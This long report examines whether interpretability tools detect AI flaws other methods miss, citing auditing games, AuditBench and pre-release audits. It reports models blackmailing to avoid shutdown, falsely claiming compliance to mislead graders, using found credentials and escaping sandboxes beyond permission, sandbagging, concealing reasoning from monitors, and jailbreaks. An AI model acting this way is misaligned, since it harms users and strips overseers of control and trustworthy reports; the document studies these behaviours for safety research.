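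The same test also showed that Goodfire's model is less sparse than its headline figure suggests. Goodfire's calculation left out one expert that is always on. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12% if all the neurons are ranked together, compared with 7.8% in the original result. This doesn't refute the 90% figure, because a model can use many neurons that each have one clear job. In November, inneratom-ai was still planning the study that would test the 90% figure.

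### How two maps of one model can differ

Even two competent teams that study the same layer can come back with different lists of features. One reason is that a sparse autoencoder's training can favour combinations over their parts. Suppose a layer records "red" along one axis and "square" along another, so a red square produces the activations (1, 1). An autoencoder with two features can represent this exactly as

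(1, 1) = 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1)

and pays a sparsity penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. An autoencoder with room for a third feature can point it diagonally, in a direction of length 1:

(1, 1) = 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71)

The penalty is now only 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the lower penalty favors a separate feature for "red square" in the larger autoencoder. One team will report two features and the other three, and neither has made a mistake. In a real layer, with thousands of dimensions and millions of features, the autoencoder's size and the weight of the penalty can change which features are reported in far more ways.

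Two teams may also divide a model into different parts. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model as sparsely as autoencoder features do. Researchers can therefore trace a circuit through either, and two diagrams of the same behaviour may have no parts in common. Balsam expects the field to end up with a set of tools, each suited to a different part of the model.

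Automatic labels for the same feature can also differ. Neuronpedia, a public database of features, lists several descriptions for one autoencoder feature in Qwen3-32B. One is "the impact, the most, the risks", which suggests that the feature responds to discussions of danger. A different model generated a description of the feature as detecting very common words, especially "the" and forms of "to be". Someone looking for dangerous tendencies would investigate the feature after reading the first description but ignore it after reading the second.

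Whether a neuron seems to have a clear meaning can depend on whether researchers examine its inputs or its outputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that responds to text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and to text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. An automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

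That low figure supports Cammarata, but it measures something else. A neuron always adds the same list of numbers to the model's activations, scaled by how strongly it activates, so its effect is bound to be more consistent than the texts that trigger it. The John neuron could count as a failure in a survey of inputs and a success in a survey of outputs.

Different maps of a model can be compatible, but they conflict if they predict different results for the same experiment. If one map implies that suppressing a group of neurons will stop the model from naming Austin and another implies that it won't, researchers can suppress the group to test which is right. Comparing predictions would also show which differences between maps matter, which comparing lists of features can't.

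### Coverage and usefulness

Every coverage measure treats the parts of a model as roughly equal in importance, but some parts matter more for safety than others. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, so if 2% to 4% are unexplained, that is 40,000 to 80,000 poles, which could easily account for a dangerous tendency. The unexplained parts may also be the ones that matter most, because researchers find it easiest to label neurons for ordinary things like ships and capitals.

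An explanation of a model is also limited by the texts researchers used to produce it. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026), a commentator on Goodfire's work, points out that one of the original reasons for reverse-engineering models was to anticipate bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A description that predicts a neuron's activity on everyday text may fail in those situations. The commentator also notes that nobody outside the companies knows whether these techniques work on models with unpublished architectures, though some of the research probably carries over.

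Low coverage can still be useful. Anthropic's researchers didn't understand most of Claude Sonnet 4.5 when they made it less aware of being tested. A developer could therefore have a reliable way to detect one kind of misconduct at 3% coverage, or still have none at 90%.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons in open-weight models by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered the models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did, without needing any training. Interpretable neurons are therefore a good starting point when there are no labelled examples of a problem, but when there are, an uninterpretable classifier will usually catch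 more cases.

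## Testing whether the tools catch problems that other methods miss

The most direct test of an interpretability tool is to plant a flaw in a model and see whether people who don't know about it find it more often with the tool than without it. Researchers can't score an audit of an ordinary model this way because they don't have a list of its flaws.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test uses many models with different planted flaws and some with none, so that investigators can't score well by reporting every possible flaw in every model. The investigators don't know which models have which flaws. One group can examine the models' internals, while a comparison group has the same amount of time but only black-box methods. The organisers count the flaws each group finds and the false alarms it raises.

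The hit rate alone doesn't show whether the internal tools are worth having. Their added value is the share of flaws missed by black-box methods that they catch:

added value = flaws caught only with internal tools ÷ flaws missed by black-box methods

Suppose the organisers plant 100 flaws. The black-box group finds 60, and the group using internal tools finds 50, including 40 that the black-box group also found. The internal tools caught 10 of the 40 flaws that the black-box group missed, so their added value is 25%, even though their hit rate is lower. If all 50 had been among the 60, the tools' added value would have been zero.

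Luck can inflate this figure. If a black-box group has an even chance of finding each flaw, a second black-box group would find about half of what the first one missed, with no new tools. So to show that internal tools help, a group using them has to find more of the missed flaws than a second black-box group would.

### Anthropic's 2025 auditing game

The best-known test of this kind used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden objective. Developers often train a model using a reward model, a separate program that scores its answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Haiku model's training text included documents about a fictional Oxford paper listing 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught Haiku to exploit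 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated a model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found its hidden objective. This showed that investigators can uncover an objective that a model conceals. But with only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

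Success also relied heavily on access to the model's training data, which makes it hard to credit the internal tools with the result. Samuel Marks, one of the researchers behind the game, later acknowledged that semantic search, which finds text by its meaning, was a good alternative to sparse autoencoders. He concluded that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than he had realised.

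Marks and several colleagues then repeated the audit with AI agents in place of people. The agents succeeded when they had a sparse autoencoder trained on the same documents as the model, and failed when the autoencoder's training text left out the documents about the Oxford paper. The autoencoder may have been working largely as a search engine for incriminating documents. That is useful to a developer, but much less useful to an outside auditor who can't see the training data or to anyone looking for a flaw that no document describes.

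Another 2025 game had results more favourable to white-box methods. Its target models were sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests), and Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify them. Which methods look necessary can therefore depend on the flaw chosen for the game.

### A benchmark of 56 flawed models

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AuditBench replaces the human players with an AI agent, so researchers can run the same test thousands of times. Sheshadri and colleagues took copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, and gave each copy one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model always flatters the user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third fakes solutions to impossible programming problems.

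The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways, with documents that described it and with conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate evasive answers alone or by penalising confessions as well. Using all four combinations of training for each of the 14 behaviours produced 56 models.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the target and use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The investigator examined each target model 16 times with each tool.

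With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0%. In this tool, a second model wrote varied opening passages, and the target continued them as plain text, outside its usual role as an assistant. Two other black-box tools that used a second model in this way also raised the success rate above 50%.

The five white-box tools included sparse autoencoders and two kinds of steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour. On average, they helped only with the easiest models:

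| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Effect of adding a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitating evasive answers | +6.7 percentage points |
| Demonstrations | Imitating evasive answers | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Penalties for confessions as well | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Penalties for confessions as well | −3.8 points |

Steering the target towards honesty lowered these averages. The steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them. Without this tool, the average success rate on the easiest models would be about 51%, which is better than the 40.2% for chat alone but well below the 86.6% that the best black-box tool reached on the same models.

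The value a white-box tool adds depends on what it is compared with. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in one of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder raised the number to eight by drawing the agent's attention to features for AI governance and criticism of government. Activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, raised it to 14. Both tools greatly improved on chat alone, but with each of two black-box tools the agent found the behaviour in 15 runs, so a white-box tool could add almost nothing to either.

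Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this. The agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, because the model made up users who said they worked at Anthropic.

A useful clue didn't always lead to the right answer. For the model that faked programming solutions, the autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. A more capable agent might have made better use of the clue, so the results show only how well the tools work when one fairly small model uses them.

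The test was also unfair in several ways. Every model had a planted behaviour, and the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty, so the success rates are weak evidence about false alarms. The tools' own output did not count towards the 25,000-token limit, which favoured tools that had help from a second model. The researchers had tuned their tools on 12 of the models, including the one in which the sparse autoencoder helped reveal the view on regulation.

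### Planted flaws and natural ones

A planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by itself. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training on a single behaviour tends to change a small, recognisable part of a model's activations. A tendency that develops gradually throughout training could be spread much more widely.

Training on documents can make detection even easier, because it gives the model a description of its own flaw. The model in Anthropic's game was trained on documents that described reward-model biases as a known phenomenon. Finding the phrase "reward model bias" in its activations is real evidence of the flaw, but a flaw that arises naturally may have no such phrase associated with it. In AuditBench, the agent's average success rate across all tools was 51.3% on the easiest models, which were trained on documents, and 22.2% on the hardest, which were trained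 on demonstrations.

Some natural flaws could be easier to find than planted ones. Many of the benchmark's models readily disclosed their flaws until the researchers trained them not to, and a natural flaw may arise without such training. Nobody knows which kind of planted flaw best resembles the problems of future frontier models, so a tool that works on several kinds deserves more trust than one that works only on flaws planted by training on documents.

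### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Researchers can also compare tools without hiding anything in a model, by labelling prompts and seeing which detector classifies them most accurately. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared detectors of harmful intent, a task that matters for preventing misuse. The detectors had to identify harmful requests, even when a jailbreak disguised them.

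The researchers used Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model, with 4,046 prompts for training and 1,014 for validation. They kept another 3,850 for a harder test with unfamiliar datasets and jailbreaks. It also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question. They expected sparse autoencoders to do well on this test, because a detector relying on a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

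An ordinary linear probe performed almost perfectly, even on the harder test. A detector based on a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, it could sort prompts similar to the training data but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Probes also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction than on the original activations, which suggests that the reconstruction lost some of the relevant information.

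The autoencoders' one success was revealing irrelevant differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as whether they ended in brackets, which the researchers then corrected. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could also spot such patterns. They also found that adding autoencoders to a combination of other detectors did not consistently improve the results. This comparison is close to a direct measurement of the value autoencoders add, which was near zero for the tasks they studied.

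Marks doubts that we can learn much about sparse autoencoders from such experiments. He argues that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not produce a better detector than an ordinary probe. He also thinks a probe used only as a classifier shouldn't count as interpretability, because nobody learns anything from the direction it finds. Neel Nanda, whose team did the study, replied that a slightly worse result from the autoencoder would have been acceptable, but such a large gap suggests that it failed to find the right concepts.

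Nanda has the better case on detecting harmful requests, since a company should use whatever works. Marks's objection matters more for problems without labelled examples. An auditor who wants to know whether a model is giving its own view or what it thinks the user believes may have no data in which the two differ. Without such data, a probe can't easily learn to tell them apart, but a tool that finds concepts without labels might. Another researcher doubted that this would come up often in practice, because the effort spent on interpretability could go into collecting better data instead.

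*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes Google's attempt to use probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes needed very little extra computation because the model had already computed the activations, but probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. A probe that is nearly perfect in one study may therefore miss many cases when users paste in whole documents.

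### Activation oracles

An activation oracle lets a researcher ask a question about a model's activations in ordinary language. Researchers make one by training a copy of the model to accept recorded activations as part of its input and answer questions about them. *Activation Oracles*, which introduced the method in December 2025, used about a million training examples. For Llama 3.3 70B, training took 90 hours on one high-end processor, which is little computing for a model of that size.

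Oracles were one of the two strongest white-box tools in AuditBench, where they beat ordinary chat on eight of the 14 behaviours. Unlike a probe, a single oracle can answer many different questions without new labelled data for each.

The main danger is that an oracle may give a plausible answer that has little to do with the activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that oracles can invent details, give vague answers or, less obviously, reconstruct the text the model was reading and answer from that. If an oracle reports that a model "suspects a test", it may only have inferred that the prompt looked like a test, which anyone who read the prompt could also have guessed.

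Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could raise or lower their oracles' scores by about ten percentage points. When they asked one oracle about a model's answer on electronic locks, its response was a confidently worded but irrelevant theory about how memorable a brand name was.

Careful questioning can remove some of these errors. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes using an oracle to ask whether a model believed it was in an evaluation or in real use. The researchers took activations from three depths in the model and asked the question with its two options in both orders, in case the oracle favoured whichever came last. These steps control for the wording but can't show that the oracle is reading a belief rather than guessing from the context.

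### Descriptions without a question

Natural language autoencoders, pairs of modules that turn activations into English and back, avoid part of this problem because they aren't given a leading question. An oracle asked whether a model represents the user as Russian can simply answer yes, so an unprompted description that mentions Russian is better evidence.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure how well the descriptions preserve the original activations:

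share explained = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error ÷ variance of the activations)

The tools recovered between 60% and 80% of the variation in the model's activations, so even a good description loses a fifth or more. The researchers also checked whether the descriptions matched anything the model used. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet that would end in "rabbit", its activations at the end of the first line produced descriptions about a rabbit. They changed these descriptions to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

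The descriptions contain many false statements. They are more reliable about broad themes than about names or quotations, and a claim that appears at several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. The researchers learned this by comparing claims about the text with the text itself. They can't check claims about the model's beliefs this way, and auditors care most about those claims.

In the repeat of the auditing game, agents equipped with the tool found the cause of the model's behaviour without access to its training data, which sparse autoencoders had not enabled them to do. The result is impressive, but the researchers built the tool from the flawed model itself, so it started with some of that model's knowledge of the fictional paper. The tool worked at a layer just before the middle of the model, but a version trained at a layer two-thirds of the way through produced no mention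 of reward models. It also didn't help agents find significantly more of the individual quirks. When the only training data agents could search was the text from the model's first stage of training, they did well without the tool and gained nothing from it.

The tool is also limited by how much compute it needs. It generates about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so running it on a whole transcript becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. It is better suited to examining a few suspicious passages, whereas a probe can check every token of every conversation.

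### The J-space study

Anthropic's next method is much cheaper to run. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which the company published in July 2026, estimates which words a set of activations would make the model more likely to say, now or later. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activations *h* at one token would affect the final layer's activations at that token and all later ones. They averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

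J = average of (∂h_final ÷ ∂h)

They then passed J × h through the model's last step, which turns activations into a score for each word. The highest-scoring words are a rough list of what the model is prepared to talk about. J-space is the set of activation patterns that a small number of these words can describe.

In the study's blackmail test, a model could threaten to reveal an affair to prevent its own shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 ordinary runs, and it usually wrote that the situation was a test. After the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation" from its activations, it mentioned a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

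A tester who had only the first 180 answers would have seen no example of this tendency. The white-box intervention added value by revealing it, although a more realistic scenario might have revealed it too. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused because blackmail is wrong. Such an intervention also creates a slightly different model from the one people use, so the 7% isn't an estimate of how often Claude would blackmail someone in real life.

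The method also detected the planted motive from Anthropic's 2025 game. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the 25 highest-scoring words on unrelated prompts, including a simple multiplication question, and never appeared for a normal version of the model. But the researchers knew which words to look for. Someone who didn't know would have had to notice them among many ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant".

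A second flawed model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On harmless coding requests, words such as "secretly" and "trick" scored highly even though the model's answers gave no sign of deception. Some of this signal was present after the model was trained on documents about cheating, before any reinforcement learning on the tasks. High scores for such words may therefore partly reflect the documents a model was trained on rather than what it intends to do.

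Anthropic also gave the method to an AI investigator to assess 18 claims about what Claude Opus 4.6 was thinking in six transcripts. The investigator did about as well as one using natural language autoencoders on four of the transcripts and worse on the other two. This comparison favoured the autoencoders, because the researchers had used them to establish the correct answers. It therefore measures how far the two tools agree and can't reveal how often both are wrong.

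The method can miss a flaw for several reasons. It scores only single tokens, so a concept such as "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Its word lists don't show how the words relate, and some make no sense to the researchers. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the J-space also isn't involved in most of what a model does, such as speaking fluently and recalling simple facts. If a model misbehaved so often that the behaviour became automatic, that behaviour might not pass through the J-space.

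### Pre-release audits and incident investigations

Interpretability contributed to at least two of Anthropic's pre-release audits in 2026, mostly by explaining behaviour that researchers had already noticed. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another language to a prompt in English. Natural language autoencoders indicated that the model had classified the user early on as a foreign speaker. The researchers suspected a fault in the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English with their answers left in the original language.

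In the audit, researchers also examined why the model sometimes ignored its tools' results. In one test, they rigged a calculator to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator, and an attribution graph supported this. The model apparently relied on its own arithmetic and wasn't planning to deceive anyone, but it still should have told the user about the discrepancy.

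In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the instructions for one task prohibited macros, a type of shortcut. The model used one anyway and added a line to its script claiming that it hadn't. Anyone who read the script could see that the line was false. The descriptions of the model's activations also referred to misleading whoever would grade the task, which added a likely motive.

The misbehaviour in these three cases was visible in the output, so none of them counts towards added value as defined above. They were still useful, because a developer who knows that a problem comes from bad training data can remove the data. With only the symptom to go on, the developer may instead train the model to hide the problem.

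The strongest evidence that the tool can detect problems is the test awareness it found in Opus 4.6. On seven of the ten evaluations where it found signs of this awareness in more than 5% of transcripts, the model never wrote that it suspected a test, so reading its answers would not have revealed the suspicion. The tool's estimates also moved in the expected direction when researchers made the prompts more realistic or changed the model's activations directly. But nobody can observe what the model actually believes, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that asking the model afterwards might also work. They prefer their tool partly because a deceptive model could lie.

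The blackmail evaluation gives a rare indication of how much the tool can miss, because the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. Those statements identified some of the cases the tool should have detected, but it detected awareness less often than the model expressed it. The researchers checked only 50 random tokens in each response, which could explain some of the misses, but the tool often found no sign of awareness even in tokens next to a written suspicion.

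Anthropic has also used interpretability to investigate unauthorised actions by its models on real computer systems. Unlike pre-release auditors, these investigators already know which model misbehaved and when. In the case involving the UK AI Security Institute, the institute had already reported what the model did. A convincing explanation could help prevent a repeat, but an investigation after the fact doesn't show how often the same tools would have detected such actions in time.

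### False alarms when problems are rare

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if the problem is rare enough. Suppose a tool catches 90% of bad cases and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, and one case in 1,000 is bad. Out of 100,000 cases, 100 are bad and the tool catches 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 good cases. The share of alarms that are real is

90 ÷ (90 + 999) = 8.3%

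so investigators would have to examine about 12 alarms to find one real problem. This may be acceptable if each check takes a minute, but not if it takes a specialist a day.

Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last few bad cases. Perfect detection would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 9.1%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. A second check can have a similar effect. If another equally accurate tool examined every alarm, and its mistakes were independent of the first tool's, 81 real alarms and about ten false ones would remain. Two tools that read the same activations may well make the same mistakes, so a black-box check would often be a better second step.

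The available figures suggest that a 1% false alarm rate would be hard to achieve. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their measure of test awareness to 50 ordinary coding transcripts, it flagged two, or 4%. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the descriptions were understandable, but the model wasn't being tested. With so few transcripts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. In the example above, a 4% false alarm rate would mean that only about 2% of the alarms were real.

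The same detector can be much more useful for auditing models than for monitoring conversations. If one new model in ten had a serious hidden flaw, and a tool had a 90% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate, about 91% of its alarms would be correct. That share is higher than it was for conversations because flawed models are far more common in this example than bad conversations were in the other.

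To show that the false alarm rate is below 1%, researchers would need about 300 clean cases with no alarms. That is easy with transcripts, because a company has millions of them. Testing that many whole models would be very expensive, and AuditBench's 56 models would be too few even if none had a planted flaw.

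## Estimating what a shortfall would cost

Detection rates and false alarm rates describe how well a tool works, but not how much is at stake when it fails. Doing too little interpretability research could be costly in at least six ways:

- Developers release models with serious flaws that nobody has noticed.
- Investigators take longer to explain an incident, or never explain it.
- Businesses can't use AI where they have to explain their decisions, as in mortgage assessment.
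- Developers delay models because they can't show that they are safe.
- Governments have only weak evidence for or against regulation.
- Scientists miss discoveries that lie buried inside accurate models.

Some of these costs have begun to appear, while others are only predictions. A cost of either kind counts toward the shortfall only if more interpretability research would prevent it. If a company postpones a model's release to repair its servers, for example, knowing more about the model's internals would not shorten the delay.

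### Costs that have begun to appear

Nobody can count unnoticed flaws, so the evidence is about flaws that somebody noticed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a simulation of how Astra would have handled 54,218 past coding tasks from OpenAI employees. An automated monitor flagged 34 responses for serious misbehaviour, meaning something a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user asked why a service was sending duplicate notifications, and Astra found the service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission. These cases show that frontier models reach users with serious flaws. They don't show that interpretability would have helped, because the monitor found them without examining the model's activations.

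There is better evidence that opacity makes investigations inconclusive. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges and found that it sometimes attacked outside software projects, even inventing identities to get malicious code accepted. It attacked in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often wrote that the environment might be simulated, but the institute could not tell how much this influenced its actions. If Astra attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the results are much weaker evidence that it would attack real projects. But in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly claimed that parts of their environment were simulated and then went beyond their instructions.

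The institute was still running experiments to answer the question when OpenAI published the results. White-box methods suit such questions because researchers can suppress a model's awareness of a test and see whether it behaves differently, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Delays are easier to observe. After OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI tightened its controls and later paused any Astra work that did not meet them. Anthropic has postponed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks. If each week of delay costs a developer $100 million in profit, and better interpretability would have shortened a six-week delay by one week by settling some doubts sooner, the avoidable cost is $100 million. Better tools could also lengthen a delay by revealing a problem that the developer has to fix, though the extra time would probably be worthwhile.

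A longer delay may follow. OpenAI has promised not to accept a decline in monitorability beyond a limit, which it did not specify, unless it finds new ways to show that a model's alignment extends to unfamiliar situations. In the meantime, it monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, which it says takes significant compute. Probes would need far less, so they could save money if reliable enough to replace some of this monitoring.

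### Costs that are still predictions

Amodei argues that a shortfall would have several of the other effects, but he does not measure them. Besides the legal barrier to using AI in mortgage assessment, he argues that opacity keeps AI out of other financial and safety-critical work because developers can't set firm limits on its errors.

The legal barrier costs less than the value of the business it blocks, because lenders can use simpler models that they can explain. If a lender loses $50 million a year to bad loans with a simple model and would lose $45 million with an opaque one, the barrier costs it at most $5 million a year. Interpretability would recover that money only if the explanation were legally sufficient, and an attribution graph that accounts for part of one answer may not be. Safety-critical work is more demanding than lending, because the operator of a power station needs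 a limit on every error the model could make rather than a reason for each decision.

Weak evidence can lead governments to pass unnecessary rules or to reject rules that would have prevented a disaster. Amodei argues that the opacity of AI models makes their risks hard to prove, which makes it hard to win support for reducing those risks. Some of the current evidence is weak. Apollo Research spent three days testing Astra for deception and sabotage. In 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest, the model wrote that it was being evaluated. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence that the model was aligned or misaligned.

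Better interpretability would not remove every doubt that matters to regulators. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for models that double the company's rate of AI progress. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator thezvi argues that Anthropic can't be confident it is below that threshold, because the nonprofit METR estimated the speedup at about 1.9 times and possibly as much as 3. This uncertainty comes from measuring capability, so probing a model's internals would not reduce it.

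The scientific loss is the hardest to estimate. AI models can predict DNA and protein data accurately without showing biologists why the predictions are right. The knowledge is then in the model's parameters, and interpretability is the most direct way to recover it. But much AI-assisted science doesn't have this problem. Anthropic claims that Claude Fable 5.2 completed a calculation about black holes that had been too laborious to finish in 2003, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Physicists can check a written calculation line by line without knowing anything about the model. The loss is greatest where a model produces only a prediction, though even an unexplained prediction may be good enough to design a drug.

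### A simple estimate

Unnoticed flaws are the easiest cost to put into a formula. For one new model,

avoidable loss = p × m × d × a × L

where

- p is the chance that the model has a serious flaw;
- m is the share of such flaws that other methods miss;
- d is the share of those missed flaws that better interpretability would catch;
- a is the chance that the developer acts on a catch;
- L is the loss if nobody stops the flaw.

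With invented values, the result might be

0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.8 × $10 billion = $48 million

Among 1,000 such models, 100 would have a serious flaw and other methods would miss 30 of them. Better interpretability would catch six of the 30, and developers would act on about five.

The estimate depends heavily on whether different methods miss the same flaws. Suppose a dangerous behaviour appears only in a situation that no tester thought to create. Black-box tests won't reveal it, and activations recorded during those tests may contain no sign of it either. If this overlap reduces d from 0.2 to 0.02, the avoidable loss falls to $4.8 million, even if the interpretability tool finds as many flaws overall.

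There is some evidence for p, but its value depends on what counts as serious. By the standard of the 34 flagged responses, p is close to 1, because both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, misbehaved in this way. OpenAI has a higher category for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan, and the monitor put no response from either model in it. With no cases in 54,218 tasks, the true rate could be as high as about one in 18,000 tasks, or higher if the monitor failed to recognise such plans.

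Auditing games give some idea of m and d. In AuditBench, the investigator found the hidden behaviour in 58% of runs with the best black-box tool, which would put m at about 0.4. White-box tools added little on average. But these results come from testing today's tools on planted flaws, while d depends on what better tools would add.

Only individual cases are available for estimating a. OpenAI responded to the decline in Astra's monitorability by expanding its monitoring and releasing the model, so a warning can lead to action without stopping a release. Anthropic assesses risk by describing what has changed since the previous model. Thezvi worries that this could let a company dismiss a series of small deteriorations one at a time. If he is right, a will be lowest for problems that develop gradually.

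L is little better than a guess, and using an average can be very misleading. Suppose 99% of serious flaws cost $10 million each and 1% cost $1 trillion. The average is about $10 billion, as in the example, but almost all of it comes from the rare disasters. If the tool catches 20% of the ordinary flaws and none of the trillion-dollar ones, the avoidable loss falls from $48 million to about $48,000. A detection rate from an auditing game can therefore be used in the formula only if the tool works equally well on the most damaging flaws.

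### Irreversible losses

The formula fails when a loss is irreversible. Multiplying a probability by a loss makes sense for an insurer, who collects premiums on thousands of houses and uses them to replace the few that burn down. Savings on other models can't make up for a catastrophe from which people never recover, and nobody could learn from the mistake. L also has no correct dollar value. One analyst might choose $100 trillion, while another might treat the loss as infinite, which would justify any amount of spending for even the smallest reduction in risk.

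Estimating how much the research would change the probability of disaster is more informative than estimating a loss in money. Suppose one in 100 of the serious flaws that other methods miss would cause an irreversible disaster. With p at 0.1 and m at 0.3, the chance of disaster is 0.03% for each model and about 3% over 100 models. If better interpretability catches 20% of the dangerous flaws and developers act on 80% of those catches, the chance over 100 models falls to about 2.5%. This estimate doesn't require an invented value for L, so people can disagree openly about how much the reduction of half a percentage point is worth.

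### Why other methods may be missing more

Other methods may be missing a growing share of flaws because the chain of thought is becoming a less reliable guide to what models do. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports OpenAI's statement that reading the chain of thought helped its researchers reduce misbehaviour. Newer models give those researchers less of it to read.

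Anthropic's Jack Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is better than its predecessors at solving problems without written reasoning, so a person who reads its chain of thought may find no trace of a harmful plan. The company's tests of covert behaviour support this concern. Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news report, quotes Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 was better at concealment than its predecessors in several evaluations, especially when monitors couldn't see its reasoning. Anthropic considers the model's absolute performance on these tests low enough that people can still expect to detect harmful actions in high-stakes situations. thezvi reports that Anthropic acknowledged the new capabilities weakened parts of its safety argument but did not think they changed the conclusions.

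Anthropic's researchers gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, the record of a task that already included small steps to compromise research. According to *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, the later of two versions continued the attempt in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6. When Mythos Preview continued, its outputs were much more likely to be unfaithful to its written reasoning.

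Mythos 5.2 behaved better in some other tests. Anthropic put it in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment for running software, and gave it tasks, most of which it could not solve without escaping. It used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But more often than any other recent Claude model, it also expressed suspicion that it was being tested. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic thinks this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the improvement may therefore come from this suspicion.

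OpenAI has published more detailed evidence of a decline in monitorability. In its test, a second model reads Astra's chain of thought and answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint influenced its answer. The score depends on both detecting the behavior when it occurred and recognizing when it didn't, so the second model can't score well by flagging everything. Astra's chain of thought scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths.

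The main reason is that Astra's chains of thought are shorter, and more of them are empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared long chains of thought of similar length, most of the gap disappeared, but not all. In one set of health questions, researchers made a change to the prompt that shifted Astra's answers. Its written reasoning justified those answers on grounds that seemed unrelated to the change, although its final answers acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did.

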